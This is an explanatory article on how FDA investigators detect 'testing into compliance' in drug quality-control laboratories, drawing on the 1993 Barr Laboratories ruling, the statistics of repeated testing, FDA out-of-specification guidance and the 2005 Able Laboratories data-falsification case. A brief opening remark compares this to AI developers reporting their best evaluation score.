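# Audit-trail review and "testing into compliance" in FDA drug laboratory inspections, and what carries over to logs of AI evaluation runs

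## How a drug batch is tested and what records the test leaves

Testing into compliance means repeating a test until it passes, then reporting only the passing result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prohibits this in the laboratories where drug makers check their own products. Its investigators look for it mainly by comparing records, such as a signed worksheet and the files on an instrument's computer. Much of this work relies on the audit trail, a secure, computer-generated record of who created, changed or deleted data, and when. AI developers can select results in a similar way by running the same test tasks on a model several times and publishing one score. Those runs also leave log files, but whether the drug investigators' methods would work on them depends largely on what each kind of record contains and who can alter it.

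### Why the maker tests its own batches

Patients cannot tell by looking at a tablet whether it contains the right dose, and testing a tablet destroys it, so manufacturers test a small sample from each batch. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. Results from so few tablets can support a conclusion about the whole batch only if the plant made it under steady, documented conditions, which the US CGMP rules require.

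*Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), known as Part 211, sets the rules for finished drugs and is available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Before a firm releases a batch, its laboratory must determine that the batch meets its specifications, and the firm's own quality control unit must approve or reject it. The FDA inspects the plant and reads the records, but for most drugs it does not repeat the batch tests. The testers work for a company that loses money when a batch fails, and the records are the main check on that conflict of interest.

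A specification is the range a test result must fall in before the batch can be released. The FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993), a manual for the agency's staff, mentions a product with a release range of 90.0 to 110.0 percent of the labelled drug content, and a tighter range of 95 to 105 percent for the powder blend before it is pressed into tablets. A single result outside the range is called out-of-specification (OOS), and the firm must investigate it before setting it aside.

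Most of the disputed results come from a handful of tests. An assay measures the overall amount of active ingredient, usually in several tablets ground together. Content uniformity testing measures tablets one at a time, because a batch can average 100 percent of the labeled amount while some tablets contain 80 percent and others 120. In a dissolution test, the analyst stirs tablets in warm liquid and measures how much drug has dissolved after a fixed time, as a stand-in for release in the gut. Impurity tests detect breakdown products and manufacturing residues, often at a few tenths of a percent or less. Firms repeat many of these tests on stored samples at intervals up to the expiry date. A failure in this stability testing can be harder to handle than one found before the batch is released for sale, since the batch may already be in pharmacies.

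Test results also determine whether a product reaches the market. A firm that wants to sell a generic drug, a chemical copy of an existing one, files an abbreviated new drug application (ANDA). The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jose Concepcion*, a criminal charge against a laboratory supervisor at a generic drug maker, describes the ANDA as data showing, among other things, that the firm's product is safe and consistently equivalent to the original. Reviewers at headquarters see only part of that data. According to the FDA guide, applications usually contain the results and methods, because including every measurement would make them enormous and repetitive. A firm could therefore file its good results and keep the bad ones at the plant. This is partly why the FDA conducts pre-approval inspections, in which a team compares the raw data on site with the figures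 in the application.

### One HPLC run, from the balance to the reported number

Most of the cases centre on high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC). A pump pushes liquid through a column, which is a narrow tube full of fine particles. The components of a dissolved sample travel through the column at different speeds, so they come out at different times. A detector at the far end, often one that measures the absorption of ultraviolet light, records each component as a peak on a trace called a chromatogram. The area under a peak is proportional to the amount of the substance. To convert the area to milligrams, the analyst needs a standard, a solution of the same drug at a known concentration.

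Suppose an analyst assays tablets that should each contain 100 mg of drug and that weigh 250 mg on average. The analyst grinds up 20 of them, weighs out 125.0 mg of the powder, which ought to contain 50 mg of drug, and dissolves it in 100 mL of liquid. For the standard, the analyst dissolves 50.0 mg of 99.8 percent pure reference material in the same volume. The balance prints a slip with each weight, commonly with the date and time. The analyst puts the slip in a notebook or on a worksheet and also records the lot number, the method and the dilutions there. The 1993 guide calls for bound books or prenumbered sheets, so that the laboratory can account for every page. By then, investigators had found firms that jotted results on loose paper and copied out the good ones, and had also found calculations on desk calendars.

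The next steps take place in the chromatography data system (CDS), the software that runs the instruments, stores the raw data files and calculates results. The analyst enters a sequence, which is the planned list of injections. It typically starts with a blank and several injections of the standard, followed by the samples, with the standard injected again at intervals. An instrument method sets the flow rate, detector wavelength and run time. The CDS stores the sequence and the method. If its audit trail is on, the CDS also records who created them and when. The analyst also enters the date, time and lot in the instrument's logbook, which in many laboratories is still a paper book beside the machine.

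Sample results count only after the system passes a suitability check. The instrument injects the standard several times, and the peak areas must agree, often to within a relative standard deviation of 2 percent. If they vary more, the analyst has to find the fault before going on. A properly run check with standard solutions tests only the equipment and gives no information about the batch.

The autosampler then draws a few millionths of a litre from each vial in turn and injects it. Each injection produces a raw data file, which holds the detector signal over time and the time it was acquired. Under the 1993 guide, investigators should expect consecutive files to have consecutive injection times, and a written explanation for any missing file.

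Turning the signal into a peak area takes some judgement. In a step called integration, the software marks the start and end of each peak and draws a baseline beneath it. The settings for this step make up the processing method. Analysts sometimes have good reason to change them, for example when the baseline drifts or two peaks overlap. Recalculating a result from existing raw data with changed settings is called reprocessing. In its guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the FDA asks that the audit trail of an HPLC run include the user's name, the date and time, the integration settings and the details of any reprocessing.

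The final calculation is short. Because both solutions have the same volume, the volumes cancel, and the drug content per tablet is

$$\frac{A_{\text{sample}}}{A_{\text{standard}}} \times m_{\text{standard}} \times P \times \frac{W}{m_{\text{powder}}}$$

where $A$ is a peak area, $m$ a mass, $P$ the purity of the standard and $W$ the average tablet weight. Suppose the standard gives an average area of 1,250,000 units and the sample 1,115,000. The content is then 0.892 × 50.0 × 0.998 × 2, or 89.0 mg. That is 89.0 percent of the label, and out of specification if the range is 90 to 110.

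A small change would be enough for this result to pass. If the analyst redraws the baseline so that the sample peak's area grows by 1.5 percent, and leaves the standards unchanged, the result becomes 90.4 percent. Entering the powder's weight as 123.0 mg instead of the measured 125.0 mg gives 90.5 percent. Neither change would be obvious from the final figure, but a reviewer could catch the first in the processing method and the audit trail, and the second by checking the worksheet against the balance slip.

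Part 211 requires a second person to review the original records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with the standards, and to sign to show that the review was done. The word "original" matters because reviewers in many laboratories used to receive printouts rather than the original electronic records.

### Why a signed printout can look complete

In an answer dated August 2010, the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* rejected some firms' view that a printed and signed chromatogram was the official record and the electronic file no longer mattered. The printout has a curve, a table of peak areas, a lot number, a date and often two signatures. But it generally lacks the injection sequence, the instrument method, the integration method and the audit trail, so it is not a true copy of the data behind it. Laboratories may still use printouts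 for day-to-day review, but they must keep the electronic record and have it ready for their own quality staff and for investigators.

Suppose that in the invented assay the analyst gets 89.0 percent in the morning, prepares a fresh solution from the same batch, gets 91.2 percent in the afternoon and prints only the second run. Everything on the printed pages is true. The standards passed and the arithmetic is right. A reviewer who checks every line will find no error, because the problem is the missing morning run. The CDS still holds that run's raw data file, with the time it was acquired. The logbook may also show two uses of the instrument for one lot, and the balance may have printed a second pair of slips.

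A simple balance or pH meter may produce only a printed slip, and that slip is then the original record. With an electronic chromatogram, a user can reopen the file, move the baseline and get a new result. This is useful to an honest analyst, but it is also why the history of changes should be kept with the data. The electronic record is better than a printout only where the software keeps every version and the analyst cannot erase any of them.

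### The rules on records

The FDA's findings often cite five provisions. The broadest, section 211.194(a) in the eCFR text, requires laboratory records to include "complete data derived from all tests necessary to assure compliance" with specifications. It lists the description of the sample, the methods, the weights, all graphs and charts from the instruments, the calculations, the results, and the signatures of the tester and the reviewer. A firm could argue from the words "all tests necessary" that an unofficial injection was not a test. The FDA rejects that argument in its guidance, which says that obvious errors and failing or suspect results all belong in the retained records, even when the firm has a sound reason to disregard them.

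Under section 211.68(b), only authorised staff may change computer records. The firm must check the computer's input and output for accuracy, and keep backup data that are exact, complete and secure from alteration, accidental erasure or loss.

Section 211.192 requires the quality control unit to review all production and control records before the firm releases a batch. The firm must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy or failure to meet a specification, even if the batch has already shipped. The investigation must cover other batches and products that the same fault may have affected, and the firm must keep a written record of it that includes the conclusions.

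Section 211.165(f) requires a firm to reject drug products that fail their specifications. It permits "reprocessing", which here means reworking the physical material, not recalculating a chromatogram. A firm that wants to save a batch without reworking it must therefore show that the failing result was a laboratory error. How much retesting a firm may do to show this was the central question in a 1993 federal court case.

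Part 211 dates from 1978 and does not use the term "audit trail", which appears in a separate regulation on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11. Part 11's section *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR) requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when operators create, modify or delete records. Changes must not obscure earlier entries, and the firm must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself. After companies objected that broad readings of Part 11 would raise costs and discourage new technology, the FDA said in 2003 guidance that it would use discretion in enforcing several requirements, including audit trails. It continued to enforce the underlying record rules, which it calls predicate rules. So when investigators find an audit trail switched off, the agency can cite the firm under section 211.68(b) for failing to control its computer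 records, without relying on Part 11.

Part 211 applies to finished medicines. Plants that make only the active ingredient fall under the general CGMP requirement in the drug statute, and separate FDA guidance sets similar expectations for their data.

### From Form 483 to prosecution

A drug made in breach of CGMP is legally "adulterated", but the FDA says this does not necessarily mean anything is wrong with the drug. The agency therefore does not have to prove that a batch was defective, which would often be impossible once the failing data was gone. For the same reason, even a serious finding about records does not establish that patients received bad medicine.

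The mildest formal step is Form 483, the list of observations that investigators give the firm's management at the end of an inspection. It reflects the investigators' judgement, and the agency decides later whether the practices broke the law. A reply is voluntary, but in draft guidance FDA (2026) recommends sending one within 15 business days and warns that a later reply will not ordinarily delay further action. That action may be a warning letter, in which the agency formally states the violations and demands correction.

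An import alert is a quicker and often more costly measure that the FDA can use against plants abroad. FDA's *Import Alert 66-40* (2026) has a "Red List" of foreign plants whose drugs border staff may detain without examining the shipment. To get off the list, a firm must show that it has resolved the problem. If the FDA has also sent a warning letter, it will generally reinspect the plant before removing the firm from the list. The FDA does not have to take these steps in order, and a firm's promises to improve do not prevent the agency from acting at any time.

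The government can then ask a court for an injunction to stop a company from violating CGMP. These cases often end in a consent decree, a court order whose terms the company has accepted. The decree can require the company to repair its facilities, retrain its staff and do extra testing, and a company that violates it can be held in contempt of court.

Prosecution is the most severe step, and individual employees can face it as well as companies. The U.S. Department of Justice charged Concepcion, who had joined his firm as a chemist, with conspiring to put adulterated and misbranded drugs on the market. The only specific act the department listed was falsifying stability data for a prescription painkiller.

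## Barr Laboratories, 1993: retesting until a batch passes

Barr Laboratories made generic drugs at Northvale, New Jersey, and Pomona, New York. When a batch failed a test, the firm often tested it again and released it if the new results were good enough. Part 211 does not specify how many times a laboratory may repeat a test before deciding that a batch has failed. The FDA and Barr litigated that question in federal court in 1992, and Judge Alfred Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey answered it in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (812 F. Supp. 458, 4 February 1993). Barr had written much of its retesting practice into its standard procedures, so the two sides argued less about concealed results than about how to interpret a failing result when other tests of the same batch passed.

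### The inspections and the lawsuit

FDA investigators inspected Northvale in August and September 1989 and left a Form 483 with six general observations, including that Barr had not investigated failures or explained its retests. Investigators returned to both plants between May and September 1991 and criticised nineteen products at Pomona alone. In February 1992 they listed 75 observations at Northvale and 47 at Pomona, many of them repeats from earlier visits.

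Barr sued first, in April 1992, complaining that the FDA was regulating it by ad hoc rules. The government sued in June, asking for an order to suspend or recall many of Barr's products. Wolin compared the parties to "a humorless warden and his uncooperative prisoner". The combined hearing ran on and off from August to October and produced more than 2,300 pages of testimony.

Barr was reforming its laboratories during the litigation, so some of the disputed practices had ended by the time of the hearing. The firm had rejected failing results simply because a retest passed. It had also left failing results out of the studies meant to prove its manufacturing processes reliable. A Barr employee testified that the firm used to throw away the first result of a failed microbiological test without evaluating it.

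### Whether one failing result fails a batch

The government held that one failing result meant the batch failed, unless the firm could show that the result itself was invalid. David Mulligan, the FDA inspector who testified, counted every individual result outside the specification as a batch failure. By that standard, one bad tablet in a million would fail the batch. The government's expert, Robert Gerraughty, argued that the official test procedures already allow for variability in the assay and the instrument, so a firm cannot use that variability as an excuse.

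Barr treated a first out-of-specification (OOS) result as only a signal. It considered a batch to have failed when further tests, done under a predetermined procedure, confirmed the result.

Wolin accepted neither position. He called the million-tablet reading extreme and read the regulation's phrase "appropriate laboratory determination" as allowing scientific judgement. He declined to rely alone on the government's calculated batch failure rates, which ranged from 2.0 to 44.4 percent for 31 Barr products, because they used the definition he had rejected. But he also held that specifications are absolute, so a firm cannot release a batch that tests at 91 if the limit is 93.

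His middle course depends on why the batch failed its first test. If the cause was a laboratory error, such as a wrong calculation, the wrong standard or a faulty instrument, the result is not evidence about the batch, and a retest can replace it. If an operator in the plant made the error, for example by leaving out part of the active ingredient, the test correctly showed that the batch was bad. The same is true of a process error, where the workers and machines did what they were supposed to do but the process itself was wrong, for instance because it prescribed the wrong mixing time. Once a firm has traced a failure to the plant, Wolin wrote in his seventh footnote, more retesting "for purposes of testing a product into compliance is not acceptable".

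The FDA now uses the phrase more broadly, whether or not anyone has traced the failure to the plant.

### What the laboratory may do next

Under the ruling, an analyst who gets a single OOS result must report it to a supervisor. The two then go through the notebook, calculations and instrument, and write down each step. Retesting is proper only once this inquiry is under way. Several failures, or a suspected mix-up or contamination, require a formal investigation that involves quality staff and considers other batches. Wolin gave firms thirty business days to finish either kind of inquiry.

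Wolin accepted that the inquiry will sometimes find nothing, because small influences on a test can leave no trace. The firm may not then assume a laboratory error. It must retest more than it would after an identified mistake, to find out whether the failure was an anomaly or a reason to reject the batch. Wolin left the number of retests to scientific judgement, but the firm's procedure must set in advance a point at which testing ends. If the results are still unsatisfactory then, the firm must reject the batch.

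The ruling also restricts three ways of getting round a failure without repeating the same test:

- **Resampling** means taking new material from the batch instead of testing more of the original sample. Wolin allowed it where the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), the official book of drug standards, provides for it, or where there is evidence that the first sample was unrepresentative. One witness gave the example of staff who took the first fifty tablets off a machine instead of collecting them throughout the run.
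- **Averaging** can hide a failure. Results of 89, 89 and 92 average 90, which just passes a range of 90 to 110 although two of the three results failed. Wolin said firms should generally avoid averages, and he ruled them out almost entirely for content uniformity, where the differences between tablets are the thing being measured.
- **Outlier tests** are statistical procedures for identifying a value that lies unusually far from the others. Wolin barred firms from using them to dismiss chemical results, though he allowed them for the more variable biological tests.

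Barr's written rule for chemical assays failed this standard. If the laboratory inquiry was inconclusive, two more analysts retested the sample. If both results passed, Barr averaged all three and released the batch when the average was within range. Barr would therefore have released a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91. Barr's own statistician, Sanford Bolton, testified that a firm cannot discard an OOS result because two retests of the same sample passed.

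The government asked for the recall of fifteen batches, and the US District Court for the District of New Jersey ordered twelve. Barr had released eight of the twelve after resamples passed, although both the first tests and the retests had produced failures. In another, a batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets contained 64.8 percent of the labelled codeine. Barr ran fifty more tests, all of which passed, but the court ordered the recall because the product had a history of uneven content and nothing suggested that the first ten tablets were unrepresentative.

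One of the three batches he spared, of the thyroid drug propylthiouracil, had also failed at first. Barr had documented the analyst's suspected errors and retested with the correct standards. Later results were good for both this batch and the codeine batch, but only this batch's file contained a reason to disbelieve the first result, and that difference matters more than the number of passes.

Judge Wolin refused to shut Barr down. He stopped distribution of 24 products until the firm completed new validation studies, and allowed it to keep selling 15 others if it tested them under the procedures set out in his opinion.

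### The arithmetic of repeated testing

Suppose a single test passes a bad batch with probability $p$. If the tests are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one pass is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For any $p$ above zero, this probability approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so a laboratory that retests enough times will pass almost any bad batch.

Suppose a batch contains 89 percent of the labeled amount of drug and the lower limit is 90 percent. Suppose also that test results are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Because the limit is one standard deviation above the true value, the batch passes a single test about 16 percent of the time. With seven independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is $1-0.841^7$, or about 70 percent.

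Averaging all the results has the opposite effect. The mean of $n$ independent tests has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.38 for seven tests. The limit is now 2.65 standard deviations above the true value, so the mean passes only about 0.4 percent of the time.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one pass | Chance that the mean of all results passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
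| 2 | 29% | 8% |
| 3 | 40% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 70% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.08% |

Both columns come from the same measurements. Extra testing improves the estimate of the batch if the laboratory uses every result, but worsens it if the laboratory keeps only the result it wanted. The selected result also tends to fall just inside the limit. In this example, passing results average about 90.5.

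The formula assumes that retests are independent, which is a strong assumption. Retests often use powder from the same grind, the same standard solution or the same analyst, so they can share an error. If they do, the chance of at least one pass falls below 70 percent, but the average also becomes less reliable because the shared error does not cancel out. If the whole error were shared, all seven tests would give the same result, and the chance of at least one pass and the chance that the average passes would both be 16 percent, the same as for a single test. An analyst who changes the technique after each failure could raise the chance of a pass well above the formula's figure.

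Barr's two-retest rule was much less permissive than unlimited testing. In the same example, it would raise the chance of releasing the bad batch from 16 percent to at most 18 percent, since both retests have to pass. Barr was also willing to resample after a failing average, which gave the batch more chances to pass. The rule's weakness is easier to see in a borderline case, such as results of 89, 91 and 91. Their average is 90.3, but its standard error is about 0.6, so the true content could easily be below 90. Three results are too few to decide, which is roughly what Wolin concluded.

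The government's rule also has a statistical problem, because a firm that tests more than it has to would reject more good batches. If a good batch fails a test 5 percent of the time, it will fail at least one of seven tests about 30 percent of the time. At an industry workshop in September 1993, former FDA compliance official Joel Davis warned that firms might cut back on optional tests if FDA investigators applied the Barr principles too rigidly (Pink Sheet, *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented*).

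### Kuwahara's objection

Steven Kuwahara, a consultant to biotechnology firms, has argued that the ruling misread statistics. In *A History of the OOS Problem* (BioPharm International, 2007), he condemns testing into compliance as plainly as the FDA does, and mentions firms that ordered seven or eight retests in search of a pass. But he says the court and the agency made it harder for honest laboratories to deal with random variation.

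According to Kuwahara, Wolin said that seven passing results are needed to overcome one failure, and a number of companies adopted a "seven replicate rule" as a result. Kuwahara calls the idea completely without scientific foundation.

The court's wording was weaker. In footnote 9, Wolin wrote that a firm cannot set aside an OOS result based on 3 passes out of 4 or 5 out of 6, "but possibly 7 of 8", and cited Mulligan's testimony. In the main text he left the number to scientific judgement and called an inflexible retesting rule inappropriate. Firms that adopted a fixed rule of seven were therefore doing what he had called inappropriate, though their choice is understandable because it was the only number available.

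Seven is also somewhat less arbitrary than Kuwahara suggests. A batch whose true content is exactly at the limit has an even chance of passing each test, so it would pass three retests in a row 12.5 percent of the time, five 3.1 percent of the time and seven 0.8 percent of the time. The opinion doesn't include this calculation, however, and counting passes wastes information. Retests of 99 are much better evidence that a batch meets the limit than retests of 90.1, but a count treats them as equal. Wolin made this mistake himself when he wrote of a "sixty-six percent chance" that the passing results for a painkiller batch were the true ones. The batch had one failure and two passing retests, which do not imply that probability.

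Kuwahara has a good point that an average estimates the central value and the standard deviation measures the spread. The table above supports him, since the mean of all seven results catches the bad batch almost every time. But he overstates how far the court disagreed. Wolin acknowledged that an average may be more informative than any single result, and said it was good practice to include OOS results in it. He objected to firms relying on a passing average without explaining the failing results in it. Kuwahara also writes, incorrectly, that the decision did not mention using a standard deviation to detect excessive variation. Wolin described the USP's limit of 6.0 on the standard deviation in content uniformity tests, and noted that the codeine batch had reached 11.1.

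Kuwahara's criticism is most convincing on outlier tests. The USP allowed them for biological tests but did not mention them for chemical ones, and Wolin took the omission as a prohibition. Kuwahara compares this to banning geometry from pharmaceutical calculations because the USP does not mention it. The FDA later adopted a better argument for the same restriction, which is that an outlier test can identify an unusual result without explaining it. Kuwahara largely agrees, since he says a drug laboratory that finds an outlier must investigate its cause.

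He objects most to the requirement that a laboratory investigate before it retests. He assumes that firms set specifications about two standard deviations either side of the mean, so that roughly 5 percent of tests on good product fail by chance. A laboratory would then spend much of its time investigating these chance failures, and would be tempted to blame laboratory error to close the file.

The strength of this argument depends on the test. If the standard deviation is 5 and the range is 90 to 110, a perfect batch will fail about 5 percent of the time. If the standard deviation is 1, as in the example above, the limits are ten standard deviations from a perfect batch, and it will practically never fail by chance. A failure then means that someone has made a mistake or the content really is low, and it makes sense to look for the cause while the solutions and glassware are still on the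 bench. The initial inquiry is also fairly light, and Wolin conceded that the line between investigating and retesting is "difficult, if not impossible, to draw". The temptation to blame the laboratory is a more lasting problem, because an invented error can remove a failing result just as effectively as a lucky retest.

### From the ruling to the FDA's guidance

The FDA worked the ruling into its laboratory inspection guide within months. The agency proposed new regulations on OOS results in 1996 but, as Kuwahara recounts, never finalised them. It set out its position in non-binding guidance instead.

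The 1998 draft of FDA's *Investigating Out of Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* described testing into compliance as objectionable and told firms to set the number of retests in advance. It was stricter than Wolin about averages, requiring every individual assay result to conform before a firm could report the mean. The FDA dropped that blanket requirement from the final version in October 2006. Under the final version, a firm may report the average if the test method specifies in advance that several complete assays make up one result and limits the variation between them. If some of the individual results fail, though, the agency still advises treating the average as a failure.

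The current version, FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), divides an investigation into two phases. In Phase I, which takes place in the laboratory, the analyst checks the results against the specification before discarding the solutions and reports any unexplained failure. The supervisor then reviews the method with the analyst, examines the raw chromatograms, and checks the instrument, the standards and the calculations, including any unauthorised changes to automated ones. If the supervisor suspects that the instrument malfunctioned briefly, they can inject the same solution again. A passing result would be strong evidence that the instrument was at fault, although the FDA warns that such theories are hard to prove.

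An analyst who notices an obvious error, such as a spilled solution, should document it immediately and not finish the test to see the result. Otherwise the analyst could keep a passing result and cite the spill only if the test failed. A laboratory can also abuse the freedom to stop a test, and the later case of Fresenius Kabi Oncology's Kalyani plant involved aborted runs.

If Phase I finds no laboratory error, the firm's quality unit leads Phase II, a full investigation that covers production and sampling and often includes retests. A written procedure must set the maximum number of retests in advance, and the firm should not change that number in response to the results. Able Laboratories exceeded its own limit. If the firm has found no error in the first test, passing retests do not invalidate the first result, and the quality unit must consider all the results together.

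The quality unit may still release the batch after an inconclusive investigation. The FDA gives an example with an acceptance range of 90.0 to 110.0, a first result of 89.5 and seven retests between 98.8 and 99.1. The production records show nothing unusual, and the other tests agree with the retests. The seven retests recall footnote 9, although the FDA does not present seven as a required number. Random assay variation does not plausibly explain the first result, which is more than nine points below retests with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the batch is good, the laboratory probably made a mistake that nobody found, and the FDA expects the firm to follow that up.

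The agency uses two other sets of numbers to explain why it does not want firms to average a failing result with its retests. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, but the retests tend to confirm the original failure. Results of 80, 85 and 105 also average 90, but suggest that the measurements are unreliable.

Most of this was already in the 2006 version. That version let a firm attribute an OOS result to laboratory error once it had performed and documented an investigation. Under the 2022 revision, the firm should not do so until it has completed an investigation that clearly establishes a root cause in the laboratory. The FDA also narrowed the role of outlier tests. Firms could previously use them as supporting evidence when judging the significance of an OOS result, but for chemical assays they may now use them only to describe how far the result is from the mean. A footnote cites the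 Barr opinion for the rule that outlier tests cannot invalidate such a result. The Pink Sheet trade article *More Change With Less Hoopla To FDA Out-Of-Specification Investigations Policy* predicted that these changes would matter much less than the 2006 guidance or the court ruling.

The revision also settled how to treat HPLC methods that average several injections from one vial into a single result. If three injections give 89.9, 90.4 and 90.3, the result is 90.2, and the FDA does not count the first injection as an OOS result as long as the spread is within the method's limits. The method has to fix the number of injections and the permitted spread beforehand, because an analyst who could add injections after seeing the first few would in effect be retesting.

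## Able Laboratories, 2005: failing results left in the electronic files

Barr had written down its retesting rules, so a judge could read them. Able Laboratories, another generic drug maker in New Jersey, had written rules much closer to what the FDA wanted, but its laboratory ignored them and hid failing results for about six years. Meanwhile, its sales nearly doubled between 2002 and 2004, to more than $103 million, and the company credited new FDA approvals for much of the growth, according to a complaint the US stock market regulator filed against a former Able executive (SEC, 2007).

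Four FDA investigators inspected Able on 29 days between 2 May and 1 July 2005. The Form 483 that FDA (2005) issued on 6 July lists twelve observations, most about the quality control laboratory.

### Two results for the same sample

The investigators compared the results in Able's release and stability reports with those in its chromatography data system (CDS), Waters Empower. When a sample failed, the laboratory had routinely taken a new sample, injected the old one again or reprocessed the data, and then reported only a passing result. The failing results were still in the electronic files, but the notebooks did not explain the repeat tests, and nobody had investigated the failures.

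In *How Able Are You?* (LCGC Europe, 2007), the laboratory consultant R.D. McDowall explained that the comparison worked because the CDS kept every result. If an analyst reprocessed a file three times, the database held three results, each with its own identifier and audit trail entry. If the system had saved only the last result, the investigators would have had to rebuild the original processing method and recalculate. The laboratory also could not switch off the audit trail, according to McDowall's *Able Laboratories Fraud Case* (2025).

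The form gives 22 batches as its main examples of hidden failures. These are some of the pairs:

| Product and test | Limit | Original result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atenolol 25 mg, dissolution of one tablet | at least 85% | 30.9% | 102.8% |
| Propoxyphene with acetaminophen, propoxyphene in one blend sample | redacted | 238.5% | 103.2% |
| Propoxyphene with acetaminophen, propoxyphene in one finished tablet | 85–115% | 117.8% | 104.2% |
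| Nitroglycerin 0.4 mg, assay | redacted | 75.8% | 101.5% |
| Prochlorperazine 5 mg suppositories, unknown impurity at 12 months | at most 0.2% | 0.56% | 0.14% |
| Methylphenidate 20 mg extended-release, drug released in the first hour | redacted | 48.9% | 43.4% |

In the last row the laboratory needed a lower number, because an extended-release tablet fails if it releases the drug too fast.

Some of these changes are far too large to come from redrawing a baseline. Raising the atenolol result from 30.9 to 102.8 percent would require a peak more than three times as big, so the reported figure probably came from a different solution.

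Some of the original results may also have been wrong. The blend sample that tested at 238.5 percent of the intended propoxyphene also tested at 218.9 percent of the intended acetaminophen. Each tablet should contain 100 mg of propoxyphene and 650 mg of acetaminophen, so at those strengths one tablet's worth of powder would hold about 1,660 mg of drug. That is impossible unless the tablet was very large, and a mistake in weighing or dilution is a likelier explanation. A proper investigation might have cleared the batch. Able did not do one, so its records don't show which failures came from laboratory mistakes and which came from defective drugs.

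The suppositories' failure looks real. In the 2.5 mg batch, the laboratory found unknown impurities of up to 0.41 percent at the start of the stability study and 0.73 percent after a year, but reported less than 0.01 and 0.04 percent. Able recalled that batch and the 5 mg batch on 5 April 2005, four weeks before the investigators arrived, because both had failed for impurities at 18 months, according to an FDA enforcement report.

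Able also sent the edited results to the FDA. Its annual reports on approved drugs contained only passing data, and it did not routinely file the alerts that the agency requires within three working days when a distributed batch fails. In March 2004 the company asked permission to stop testing the powder blend for its propoxyphene tablets, and the FDA agreed that September. Able had omitted failing results for twelve batches from the supporting data, including eight that had failed the test it wanted to drop.

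### How the laboratory replaced a result

The investigators named four methods and found that supervisors as well as analysts had substituted results. They did not say which file exposed each method, but this is fairly clear from how a CDS stores data.

One method was to cut and paste the printouts. In a dissolution test of propoxyphene tablets, two tablets released 72.8 and 73.2 percent of the drug, and the laboratory reported 98.5 and 96.9. Injections of new solutions for those two tablets would have shown later times than the others, so someone changed the headers on the chromatograms to make all the injections appear in sequence. The changes affected only the printouts, and the raw data files still held the real acquisition times and the two failing results.

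In another batch of the same product, an assay sample contained 89.9 percent of the labelled propoxyphene. The analyst changed the sample weight until the assay passed at 95.9 percent, which would have required entering a weight about 6 percent too low. The notebook did not contain the original weight, so a reviewer could not compare the two. According to McDowall, the change was made in the sequence file, so the CDS would have kept the earlier result and a record of the edits. If the laboratory had kept a balance slip, a reviewer could also have checked the weight independently.

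Analysts also changed the processing method. In one batch of acetaminophen with codeine, the codeine content varied too much from tablet to tablet. Its relative standard deviation was 8.3 percent, and LCGC Europe gives the limit as 6.0 percent. The analyst kept changing the method until the figure was 5.5 percent. Enlarging every peak by the same percentage would not have changed the relative standard deviation, so the new settings must have changed some peaks by a larger percentage than others. The original method was missing from the notebook, but the CDS had saved the result of each attempt.

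The fourth method, substituting vials, is the hardest to detect, and the form gives no example of it. A CDS stores the name the analyst typed for each autosampler position but has no record of what is in the vial. If an analyst saw a failure and then put a better solution in the same position, the system would hold two files for one sample, and the first would still show the failure. An analyst who swapped the vials before the first injection would leave nothing unusual in the CDS. Detecting that swap would take other evidence, such as a colleague's account or a new test of tablets kept from the batch.

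During the inspection, retained tablets cast doubt on one record, though it came from production, not the chromatography laboratory. The batch record for a hydrocodone product had given the wrong range for tablet thickness, 0.308 to 0.358 inches, and someone had crossed it out and written in the correct one. A separate data sheet listed 60 tablets at 0.330 to 0.334 inches, almost exactly in the middle of the wrong range. Retained tablets measured again on 10 June 2005 were within the correct range, so the 60 figures were probably not measurements of those tablets.

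### Notebooks, special samples and the number of retests

A June 2004 procedure required Able to issue laboratory notebooks in numerical order and log them. The log had large, unexplained gaps in the numbers, so Able could not show that the notebooks it had were the complete set. The gaps do not prove fraud, because staff can lose a notebook or skip a number. Former employees later admitted to forging notebooks. Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reports that their plea agreements described a "secret project, directed by the highest levels of the company" to win FDA approvals with false data.

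The laboratory also tested what it called special samples, for which it had no written procedure. In April 2004 it ran two sets of six methylphenidate tablets under that label, two days apart, and then used the results in the official stability report for the lot.

Able's retesting procedure, in force since August 2003, required the laboratory to write down the number of retests before starting them, which was the main safeguard from the Barr ruling. A second chemist had to do at least 60 percent of the retests, unless two new chemists did all of them. When a methylphenidate lot failed a dissolution test after 18 months in storage, the laboratory did not set a number of retests or follow the rule on who should do them. The investigation blamed the analyst's technique without any supporting documents, and took longer than the 30 working days that Able allowed.

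The retest of a sister lot is harder to explain. The lot had passed a test of 24 tablets, but two months later the laboratory tested six more and reported those results instead. It gave no reason on the form for replacing a passing result, and Able had not opened the investigation that its procedure required before any retest.

### Who alerted the FDA

McDowall says a whistleblower prompted the inspection. Reports from 2005 also say that insiders told the FDA about the fraud, but they describe something closer to a disclosure by the company's new management.

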